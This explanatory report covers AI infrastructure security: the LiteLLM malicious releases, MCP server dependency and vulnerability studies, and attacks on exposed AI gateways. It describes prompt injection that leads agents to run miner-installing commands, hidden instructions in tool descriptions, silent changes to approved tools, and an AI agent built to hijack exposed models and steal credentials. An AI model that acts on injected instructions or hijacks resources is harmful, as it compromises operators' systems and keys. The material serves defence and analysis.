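The malware collected keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys, according to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and left a backdoor disguised as a system service. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Removing the package was not enough, and OSV advised users to replace every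 credential the malware could have read.

Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of those packages that morning could have received the malware as a transitive dependency.

### How long the malicious versions were available

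Published figures for how long the malicious LiteLLM uploads were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package, which blocked further installs. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload, and Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives a total of about 5.5 hours.

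The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The quarantine therefore began at 13:11 or 13:24 UTC, depending on which of the two uploads PyPI counted from.

PyPI's download figures also make 40 minutes implausible. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, which would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute over 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that all versions of LiteLLM normally have about 1,700 installs a minute. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, which is compatible with PyPI's total if the downloads continued for another hour and three quarters.

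The five-hour figure covers the time until PyPI deleted the files, which Dholakia and Jaff say had happened by 16:00 UTC. By then, the quarantine had been blocking installations for more than two and a half hours. LiteLLM still advised anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for the malware, which was sensible given the conflicting times.

PyPI inferred from the download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version instead of a pinned one. The estimate is rough because it compares one morning with a weekly average. Download counts also overstate the number of victims, since a company's automated builds can download the same package many times a day.

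### Why the official container image escaped

LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official container image were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the PyPI packages that the attackers had replaced. Pinning was only part of the explanation, since the malicious package was LiteLLM itself, which the image did not get from PyPI.

The image may also have avoided compromise because the attackers did not try to change it. The credentials for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI credentials, so the malicious version of Trivy could probably read both. LiteLLM later compared its published images with the source code and found no tampering in the versions it checked, 1.78.0 to 1.82.3.

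LiteLLM's developers had pinned the packages inside the image but not the scanner that ran in the build pipeline. Build tools are easy to leave out of a dependency list because they aren't shipped to customers, but they can have access to more valuable secrets than the product does.

### Victims and arrests

On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area with a combined 14 offences over their alleged roles in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police allege that both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. The reports of the charges mention no conviction.

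Police estimate that the group broke into more than 1,000 organisations and stole over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The police put the worldwide cost of repairs at hundreds of millions of dollars. The victims include the European Commission and the code-hosting company GitHub. Some of the businesses were later extorted, according to an FBI advisory cited by Vicens (2026) in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*.

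These figures cover the whole campaign, which also went through Trivy, the npm registry and other developer tools, so they do not measure the harm caused by the two LiteLLM versions alone. People initially feared that the LiteLLM attack had reached tens of thousands of corporate systems, but that number is not a count of victims.

### A second malicious release in October

Attacks on LiteLLM continued after the arrests. On 21 October, the project's release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and to its container registries. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when the master key to an internal tool appeared in a public code repository by mistake. LiteLLM's developers removed the file containing the key but did not revoke it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to gain control of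 all the project's repositories.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC and in the container registries until 14:20. Using the official image did not protect companies this time, because the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to compromised images, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A company that downloaded a fresh copy under any of those labels got the malware.

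*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release.

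LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed that rule the same week to publish more often and release fixes for older versions. Wang notes that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway, so the change may not have mattered. But pressure to ship fixes quickly gives a project a reason to weaken the checks that protect users from malicious releases.

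### How long to wait before installing

Datadog found that half of organisations adopt new library versions within a day of release. It also found that the median dependency is 278 days behind its latest major version. Both can be true because a company can update one library the day a new version comes out and leave hundreds of others untouched. Such a company could be exposed to a malicious release in the first library and to known flaws in the others.

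The risk of installing a particular release after a delay of *d* days has two parts.

```
risk(d) = m × S(d) + f × A(d)

m     chance that the release is malicious
S(d)  chance that a malicious release is still undetected after d days
f     chance that the release fixes a flaw that outsiders could use
      against the company
A(d)  chance that someone uses that flaw against the company within d days
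```

S(d) falls as the delay grows, because users and researchers have more time to notice the malware. A(d) rises, because attackers have more time to exploit the flaw. The formula assumes that both kinds of intrusion do the same harm.

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that one release in 1,000 is malicious, that 5% of releases fix a flaw outsiders could exploit, and that a company that has not installed such a fix has a 0.1% chance per day of being successfully attacked. Suppose also that 10% of malicious releases are still undetected after one day, 2% after three days, 1% after seven and 0.5% after 14. The table gives the expected number of intrusions per 100,000 releases installed.

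| Delay | From malicious releases | From known flaws | Total | Total if security fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 day | 10 | 5 | 15 | 14.5 |
| 3 days | 2 | 15 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 7 days | 1 | 35 | 36 | 6.0 |
| 14 days | 0.5 | 70 | 70.5 | 5.5 |

If the company treats every release alike, waiting about a day works best. After that, the risk from known flaws grows faster than the risk from malicious releases falls. The best delay depends on how exposed the software is. On an internal service with a tenth of the attack rate, a three-day wait leads to the fewest intrusions in the table's range, 3.5. On a public gateway with ten times the attack rate, waiting seven days would lead to 351 intrusions, more than three times as many as installing every release immediately.

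Exempting security fixes from the wait removes most of this conflict. In the last column, the company immediately installs the 5% of releases that contain fixes and delays only the rest, so a longer wait no longer leaves known flaws open. With a seven-day wait, the total falls from 36 to 6. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fixes themselves, because the company installs them before anyone has had time to check them.

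PyPI's engineers recommend a waiting period before installing new releases, for example three days, along with a scanner that reports known flaws. Common Python installers can apply the waiting period automatically. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

The exception works only if the tool can recognise a security fix. If a fifth of the fixes in the example arrive without an advisory, the company treats them as ordinary releases and waits a week to install them, so the total at seven days doubles to about 12. Attackers may not need an advisory to find the flaw. When LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry for urgent fixes, its developers explained that they now assume attacks start when a fix is released, because anyone can ask an AI model to compare the new code with the old and find what changed.

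LiteLLM had tested the idea on a critical flaw that affected only companies with an enterprise licence. It gave those customers the fix privately from 6 October and released it publicly on 27 October, so they could upgrade before attackers could study the change. LiteLLM struggled to make sure every customer knew about the fix and installed it, and it kept the fix private a week longer than planned. The registry is now permanent. If a future flaw affects all users, those without access will stay vulnerable while paying customers are protected, although attackers will also have less information during that time. LiteLLM is considering how to include open-source users.

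Waiting periods also depend partly on other people installing new releases sooner and reporting malware. PyPI received 13 user reports about the March versions, and if every company had delayed installation for three days, fewer people would have had the chance to notice the malware. Researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases without using them in their own software, so waiting periods don't depend entirely on early users. When TeamPCP attacked telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after attacking LiteLLM, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

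A three-day wait would have blocked all three attacks. Less popular packages attract less scrutiny, so malware in them may go undetected for longer. Malware that stays inactive for the first week could also outlast a short wait in any package.

### What each defence stops

Pinning by hash would have protected existing LiteLLM users in both March and October, because the attackers published new versions instead of altering old ones. It would also have protected them if the attackers had replaced an old file. Container images have hashes too, and a company that requested its image by hash instead of by the label "latest" would not have received the October malware.

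A developer who pins an agent scaffold but has no lock file might still receive a new LiteLLM with every installation, because the scaffold accepts any recent version. PyPI's engineers warn that `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, because it lists installed packages and their versions but not their hashes.

Neither measure helps a developer who updates the lock file while a malicious release is available. A Python lock file would not have kept the malicious Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline, because the pipeline installed Trivy with the operating system's package manager. Lock files also do not cover tools that run on someone else's server and can change after a company has approved them.

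A lock file keeps the installation unchanged between updates, but neither lock files nor pins protect the update itself. A waiting period helps there by keeping out very new releases, so the measures work best together. Lock files and waiting periods both delay security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

Short-lived publishing credentials protect the project rather than the user. PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme gives the release pipeline a new credential for each release, and the credential soon expires. A thief who copied one from a build would have to use it almost at once, whereas the static credential stolen from LiteLLM kept working until someone replaced it. PyPI also attaches a record of how such a release was made, so users can notice if a later version did not come through the usual pipeline. The March versions would have stood out because the attackers uploaded them directly.

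After March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, isolated build environments and signed container images, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. These measures did not stop the October attack because the attacker had taken control of the repositories and used LiteLLM's own pipeline, which LiteLLM acknowledges "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Signatures and short-lived credentials show that a release came through the project's pipeline, which is useful only while the project controls it.

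A company can also avoid a malicious release by not using the package. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the client library of the AI company Mistral. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that incident, the attack did not affect LiteLLM's gateway, which can send requests to Mistral's models over an ordinary web connection without installing that library.

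## Agent tools and MCP servers as dependencies

Pinning, hash checks and waiting periods work only when a company has a copy of the software and can decide when to replace it. That is often not the case for an agent's tools. The sales assistant from the first section cannot answer without its database tool, so the tool is a dependency, but its code may run on another company's machine.

### How a tool differs from a package

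Developers write calls to a package into their program's code, where anyone can read them. An agent's model instead chooses tools while the agent is running, based on the name, plain-language description and schema (a formal list of accepted inputs) that an MCP server publishes for each tool. Reading the scaffold's code therefore doesn't show which tools an agent will call, so a security team has to assume that any enabled tool could run.

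MCP servers can be local or remote. A local server is usually an npm or PyPI package that the scaffold starts on the user's machine, with the user's access to files and passwords. The user can pin its version like that of any other package. A remote server is reached at a web address, and its operator chooses which version runs there, so customers can't delay an update or install a fix. The operator could replace all the code without changing the address or tool names.

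An update can affect security even if it breaks nothing. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an input that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, but a company that had written its command rules for one shell could no longer rely on them.

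Updates can also make an agent worse at its job without causing an error. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to alter the tools of 123 MCP servers in ways that imitate real updates, then compared how well 12 models did their tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Operators who notice such declines have a reason to put off updates, as vLLM's developers did when new packages kept breaking their tests.

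### Finding out which servers an application uses

Package scanners can find dependencies in Python and JavaScript projects because these projects list them in files with standard names. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked for an equivalent in 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. They used a language model to classify the code, and its classifications matched their own labels 98.3% of the time on a test set of 50 applications.

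About 85% of the applications listed their MCP servers in a file, but the file names varied widely. The most common name, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7% of the applications that used a file. Almost a quarter of all the applications used a database, sometimes alongside a file. A scanner therefore has no fixed place to look for MCP servers.

Majeed and colleagues add that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers. General databases contain many of these flaws, but they are hard to find there. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE records up to February 2026 and got 119 results, 108 of them usable. Of those, 72 were unrelated to the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. They kept 24 and now maintain a public dataset that extends beyond those 24, a first step towards the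 missing database. The dataset will help less with remote servers, because advisories list affected versions and customers may not know which version the operator runs.

An application can stop a dangerous tool call by asking the user to approve it first. Only 37.2% of the open-source applications studied did this, although 77.2% let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance. One in five had neither control, so the model's request was enough to run any connected tool. Commercial applications may be stricter. Approval is a weak defence against flawed code, because a harmless-looking request can run a faulty tool.

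### How often servers change

The official MCP registry is a public list where applications can look up servers by name. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, and 51.1% of that group had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. About 3,600 of the 8,900 servers (40.6%) had at least one silent change.

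That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any edit to a description counts as a silent change, even a corrected spelling mistake, and 3,242 servers had edited descriptions. The 370 servers that moved to a different web host under the same name are more worrying, because users' requests then go to a different machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

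The census also omits changes to tool definitions, which affect agents most directly, because the registry does not record them. *MCPEvol-Bench* partly fills this gap with the release histories of 515 servers on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Remote servers can also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* tested servers on the hosting marketplace Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much faster loss on the public internet, where many servers are short-lived tests or run on developers' laptops. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, though some may have come back. An attacker can't reach a server that is gone, but the same flawed code may reappear at a new address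 with nothing to link it to the earlier warning.

### Shared libraries

A local MCP server brings its own dependency tree. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces between July and September 2025 for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They discarded more than half as placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code, which left 8,060 servers. JavaScript accounted for 55.0% of these and Python for 38.3%.

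Guo and colleagues describe this concentration as a monoculture in which one flaw could spread to thousands of servers. Their counts of declared libraries are better evidence for this than the shared language, because two JavaScript servers may have no package in common. Python servers often check inputs with pydantic and JavaScript servers with zod, and most Java servers are built on Spring. A flaw in one of these libraries could reach many MCP servers, as the Starlette flaw did. But the researchers did not record library versions, so they could not tell how many servers had a vulnerable copy.

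They also report that 21.9% of the servers had been inactive for more than a year. This is hard to believe because Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, less than a year before they collected the data. Some of the repositories may be older projects that the marketplaces listed as MCP servers.

### Known flaws and their repairs

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the US National Vulnerability Database and the GitHub pages of 100 popular MCP servers and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Of these, 43 (81%) were taint-style flaws, in which the server passes outside text to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or fetching a web page, without checking it properly. Web developers have been making the same mistakes for decades.

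Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to Markdown, had a vulnerability. It checked only that a request contained an address, so it could fetch pages from the private network it ran on. The developer then blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that the new check was incomplete.

When the study ended, maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, although four of the fixes did not work. Fixes took an average of 37.3 days after the first public report and changed about 204 lines of code across three files. The other 12 flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The average across all 53 was about 50 days, and it will rise because those 12 were still open.

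The 37.3-day average cannot be compared directly with the 25-day median for flaws in language-model projects, because a few very slow repairs can raise an average a lot but barely change a median. The share of flaws without a fix is easier to compare. It was 23% for MCP servers and 3.1% for the language-model projects, though MCP maintainers had had less time to fix theirs.

Shi and colleagues judged that maintainers had treated 33 flaws as a high priority. Maintainers fixed eight others more slowly, replied to nine reports without fixing the flaw, and ignored three. Many MCP servers have a single developer. Padilla reported 68 flaws to maintainers and found that some fixed the problem within a day, while others did not reply for weeks.

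### Why the measurements disagree

In July 2026, Padilla searched 11 sources and found 640 working MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach, 414 of which could undergo the full set of tests. Padilla found 68 flaws and checked each by hand. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant limited access. Some of these servers required a fixed token or an access key instead, so not all of them were usable without credentials.

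Two other measurements of missing authentication give much lower figures.

| Source | Servers | What the researcher counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 internet-facing servers that underwent the full tests | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 464 internet-facing servers that responded on 21 July | Tools that anyone could use without a credential | 22.8% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with public code | Code that suggests unauthenticated network access | 9.6%, or about 6.8% after correction for false alarms |

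The second row best describes how many internet-facing servers were open to strangers. Kraishan's figure is lower partly because the registry includes many servers that run only on a user's own machine. Padilla's 91.8% may be too high for internet-facing servers in general, because some servers left out of the full tests had rejected the test requests outright. Both Padilla rows describe a small sample compared with the more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints that the search company Censys had counted in May.

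Results for hidden instructions in tool descriptions differ even more. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's tests flagged "tool poisoning" in 47 of 414. Padilla's category is broader, including servers whose tools change during a session, and it relies on automated signals whose accuracy Padilla has not yet measured.

Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that only 56% were real. For command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command, only 17% were real, and correcting for this reduced the share of affected servers from 1.06% to 0.18%. Rates from scanners that nobody has checked this way are therefore hard to interpret.

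*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scan of 10,121 servers that produced 27,123 reports, about eight times as many per server as Kraishan's scan. The researchers confirmed 124 of the 150 reports they checked, so false alarms probably don't explain the gap. Their scan also covered risks that arise when an agent uses several tools together, which Kraishan's did not.

Similar searches can give different counts of MCP flaws. A search by He and colleagues found 119 CVE records that mention MCP, from which they kept 24 flaws, 11 of them in servers. Shi and colleagues found 116 records in February 2026 and kept 35 as flaws in open-source servers. The counts differ partly because He and colleagues dropped records that were incomplete or mentioned MCP only in passing. Both groups found that poor input handling was the main cause, accounting for 75% of the flaws in He and colleagues' set and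 81% in Shi and colleagues'.

### The tool update gap

A user may approve a tool once and then use it for months. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines seven agent frameworks, including Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code. In all seven, permissions a user had granted to a tool could persist after the tool's code changed. The researchers call this the tool update gap.

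The gap makes malicious releases more dangerous. If an attacker gained control of a tool that people had already approved, they could release a harmful version with the same name, description and inputs, and neither the model nor the user would see a difference. Some frameworks ask the user to confirm each call, but the user does so without knowing whether the code has changed.

Kan and colleagues wrote the tools for their experiments, so their work shows what the frameworks permit but is not evidence that attackers have used the gap. Ordinary package managers don't usually review updates either, but an agent's user has explicitly approved the tool and may assume that the approval covers only the version they approved.

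Kan and colleagues propose tying each approval to the exact code the reviewer examined. The framework would store a hash of the tool and its installed dependencies, and any change would cancel the approval until someone reviewed the new version. This would not stop a reviewer from approving harmful code, just as signatures did not stop LiteLLM's October release. The researchers therefore also recommend limiting each tool to the access its stated function requires. For example, a tool that tidies text would have no access to the network or to password files.

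Customers of a remote server can't check its code against a hash because they don't have the code. They can compare the tool definitions the server publishes from one day to the next and limit the data and credentials the scaffold sends. Comparing definitions would still miss a change in the code that left the definitions the same.

Users may also stop reading approval requests if they see too many. Ameur and colleagues estimated the number of requests from 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. For the third-party servers, asking again whenever a tool's description or inputs changed would have meant about eight requests per upgrade. The researchers' own rule requires a new request unless the tool can be shown to accept no wider range of inputs than before, which reduces the number to fewer than three. This rule would miss the harmful updates that Kan and colleagues describe, because those leave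 the inputs unchanged.

Current software does less than either proposal would require. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found that six do not ask for new approval when a tool's inputs widen. They could not determine whether the other two do.

### Staleness, coding flaws and the model

Most of the problems these studies found are ordinary coding flaws or insecure setups. The table groups the main findings by the five sources of exposure from the first section.

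| Finding | Source of exposure | Would the newest version help? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 flaws with a working fix | Known unpatched flaw, for anyone who has not updated | Yes |
| 16 flaws with no fix or a failed one | Unfixed flaw | No |
| Tools that anyone can use without a credential | Insecure setup | Only if it changes the default settings |
| Harmful code in an update to an approved tool | Malicious release | No, the newest version is the harmful one |
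| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | Model behaviour | Only if the developer has removed them |

Updating would have closed about 70% of the 53 known flaws. None of the studies measured how many people still run the old versions, and users of a remote server have to wait for its operator to update it. The studies also provide little evidence about outdated packages inside MCP servers. Kraishan found dependencies without proper version limits at about 3% of servers, but a new installation of such a server receives the latest packages, so the risk comes more from malicious releases than from outdated packages. Padilla found signs of supply-chain problems at 14 of the 414 servers, but that category also includes risky combinations of tools.

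Whether an attacker needs the model to exploit the coding flaws depends on where the server runs, so two accounts that disagree can both be right. Shi and colleagues write that attackers typically exploit the flaws through malicious prompts, while He and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit flaws in servers without involving a model. An outsider usually can't connect to a local server on a developer's laptop, so the attack has to go through the model, for example by prompt injection. A remote server without authentication accepts requests from anyone, so the attacker can skip the model.

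This also limits defences that rely on the model. Shi and colleagues added security warnings to tool descriptions and asked GPT-4o to reconsider each call before making it. In tests with 792 malicious prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 63.9% to 0.13%. Reconsidering each call alone reduced it to 3.2%. These measures could be a useful stopgap for a local server whose maintainer has not fixed a flaw, but they would not protect a remote server that attackers can call directly. The operator of that server has to repair the code or restrict who can connect.

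## What attackers have done on exposed AI servers

Security companies have published evidence of what attackers do once they get into AI software, some of it from customers' machines and more from honeypots. In most of these cases the attackers wanted access keys and computing power.

### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that attackers broke into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server, all of which were reachable from the internet. RAGFlow lets a model search a company's documents, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks.

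On the LiteLLM gateway, the attackers copied the keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. They used the database login to copy more keys and settings, including virtual keys. They also installed software that mines cryptocurrency, deleted the scheduled tasks of rival miners, and left themselves a way to log in again.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway. It is less certain how, but describes the entry as "consistent with" combining the LiteLLM command flaw and the Starlette flaw, which together let an outsider run commands without a key. The attackers may instead have used the LiteLLM flaw alone if they knew the master key, and some gateways accept a publicly known example key.

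The RAGFlow attackers mainly wanted provider keys, and Microsoft saw no mining software. The attackers altered RAGFlow to send them a copy of each key an administrator entered from then on. Microsoft has high confidence that they came in through RAGFlow itself but low confidence about which flaw they used, if any. It lists four published flaws that could explain the break-in and a fifth that might have given the attackers an account, but it does not attribute the intrusion to any of them.

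On the Kestra server, the attackers created an automated task and used it to run commands. They read the settings of other programs on the same machine, which can include passwords and cloud keys, then installed a miner and later collected more data. Microsoft's detailed account lists CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that bypasses Kestra's login, as the likely way in, with high confidence, but its summary of the same case describes the flaw only as relevant context. In early September, FireCompass' *Weekly report new hacking techniques and critical CVEs* (2026) listed the flaw's severity as 10.0 and reported that attackers were using it to install miners, though this may partly reflect Microsoft's findings.

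The miners in these cases ran on ordinary processors, not graphics processors, so the attackers could have used almost any server the same way. AI software attracts attackers more specifically because it holds provider keys, and there is a market for stolen access to models. Using models at someone else's expense is called "LLMjacking". Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign of 35,000 attack sessions in which one group searched for exposed AI services, another tested them, and a marketplace sold discounted access to more than 30 model providers. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reported that Symantec had found an AI agent built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

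Microsoft's cases are stronger evidence than honeypot data because the victims were running real systems. But three cases are a small sample, and probably a skewed one, because miners use a lot of processing power and contact known mining services. Defenders are therefore more likely to notice them than an intruder who copies a key and leaves.

### Attacks on honeypots

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using the LiteLLM command flaw to install miners. Attackers also exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw Wiz had discovered that made LiteLLM accept made-up credentials for its MCP functions.

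LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixes the second flaw, according to *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry published on 8 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An operator who had installed 1.83.7 to fix the command flaw would therefore still have been vulnerable to the second.

On honeypots running LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build or run AI applications, some attackers probably sent prompts intended to make an agent run a command on its machine. Wiz calls this "blind prompt injection" because the attacker can't see the command's output. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Wiz did not capture the prompts, but inferred them from the commands that followed and from published examples.

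Other attackers knew LiteLLM's internal workings well enough to take the master key from the running program's memory, where it remained even when no file contained it. On honeypots with the default key, they asked the gateway which model it was using. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model or move on.

An attacker with such knowledge isn't necessarily highly skilled, because anyone can run a tool someone else wrote. Amazon's honeypots recorded attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI security testing tool, to look for API keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a platform for building AI applications, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*.

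Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws, but it gives no details of any victims. Ransomware could cost a company far more than mining.

### Gateways that accept a default key

Wiz also scanned the internet for LiteLLM gateways. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that 9.6% of 3,074 public gateways accepted the default master key or required no login. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) gives the number as 294 and says all of them accepted the key. The two accounts are compatible if gateways without a login also accepted requests that carried the default key.

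Anyone who found one of these 294 gateways could have acted as its administrator. An administrator could also run code on the machine by exploiting CVE-2026-59821, another LiteLLM flaw that Wiz discovered. Wiz's researchers showed in tests that an attacker could then obtain credentials for the operator's cloud account. LiteLLM has released fixes for the code-execution flaw and for a default that gave every visitor administrator rights if the operator had not set up authentication. These fixes do not stop an attacker from logging in as administrator if the operator sets the master key to the published example.

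The 9.6% applies only to gateways that Wiz could reach from the internet, and the share may be higher or lower on private networks. The figure doesn't show how many of those gateways attackers had entered.

### The Ollama memory flaw

Ollama is a model server that people often run on their own hardware. On 10 May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that let an outsider read parts of the server's memory by using a specially made model file. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks*, that memory could contain access keys, users' prompts and the model's replies. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1, and Ollama 0.17.1 fixes it. Nobody had reported an attack at the time of disclosure.

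Daily Security Review reports that more than 300,000 internet-reachable servers were running versions older than 0.17.1. It doesn't name the scans behind this figure or explain how they determined each server's version, and one of its headings describes the 300,000 only as "publicly reachable". The figure therefore probably counts all reachable servers, whatever their version, and the share that had the flaw is unknown.

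The figure of 300,000 may be too high even as a count of reachable servers. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, an Italian report on a scan by the security company Rapid7, lists 7,675 exposed Ollama servers on 10 November, about a fortieth as many. Patching cannot explain the gap, because a patched server is still reachable. Some operators may have closed off their servers after the disclosure, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from different counting methods.

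*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check that the web server performs before it answers. The other 98% weren't necessarily open to everyone, because a program can have its own login behind the web server. Mysterium sells a product for hiding internet traffic, so it benefits from concern about exposure.

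In Rapid7's scan, 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers (54.8%) had model names that looked like traces of unauthorised activity. This evidence is indirect, since an owner's experiments could also leave odd names, and some of the servers may have been honeypots.

These strangers would not have needed the memory flaw, because Ollama has no login by default and anyone who can connect to an open server can use its models. An operator who installed 0.17.1 but left the server on the public internet would have fixed the flaw but still let outsiders run the models.

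### AI software in the KEV catalogue

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has at least 13 entries for AI software or packages it depends on. Six are for Langflow, a tool for building agents and other model-based workflows. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* covers the first two, and *CISA adds Langflow, Trend Micro bugs to KEV* covers the entry from May 2026. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, reported the July and August entries in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). A California state advisory, Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, covers the sixth.

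LiteLLM has three entries in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added the flaw that exposed the gateway's database on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act, according to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. CISA (2026) announced on 8 June that it had added the command flaw. In September it added the MCP login flaw, along with flaws in Starlette and Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

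The November additions come from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) and 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

| Software | Purpose | Date added to the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building agents and workflows | May 2025 (CVE-2025-3248), March 2026 (CVE-2026-33017), May 2026 (CVE-2025-34291), July 2026 (CVE-2026-55255), August 2026 (CVE-2026-9198), and one other (CVE-2026-0770) |
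| LiteLLM | Gateway | 8 May 2026 (CVE-2026-42208), 8 June 2026 (CVE-2026-42271), 2 September 2026 (CVE-2026-59822) |
| Starlette | Web toolkit inside many AI programs | 2 September 2026 (CVE-2026-48710) |
| Kestra | Automating tasks | 2 September 2026 (CVE-2026-49869) |
| GPUStack | Running models on groups of graphics processors | By 10 November 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images with AI | 23 November 2026 (CVE-2026-133968) |

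Langflow and LiteLLM account for nine of the 13 entries, though their code may be no worse than that of other AI programs. Both are popular, answer network requests and often hold keys, and researchers and attackers examine them closely. None of the 13 entries is a flaw in vLLM or Ollama.

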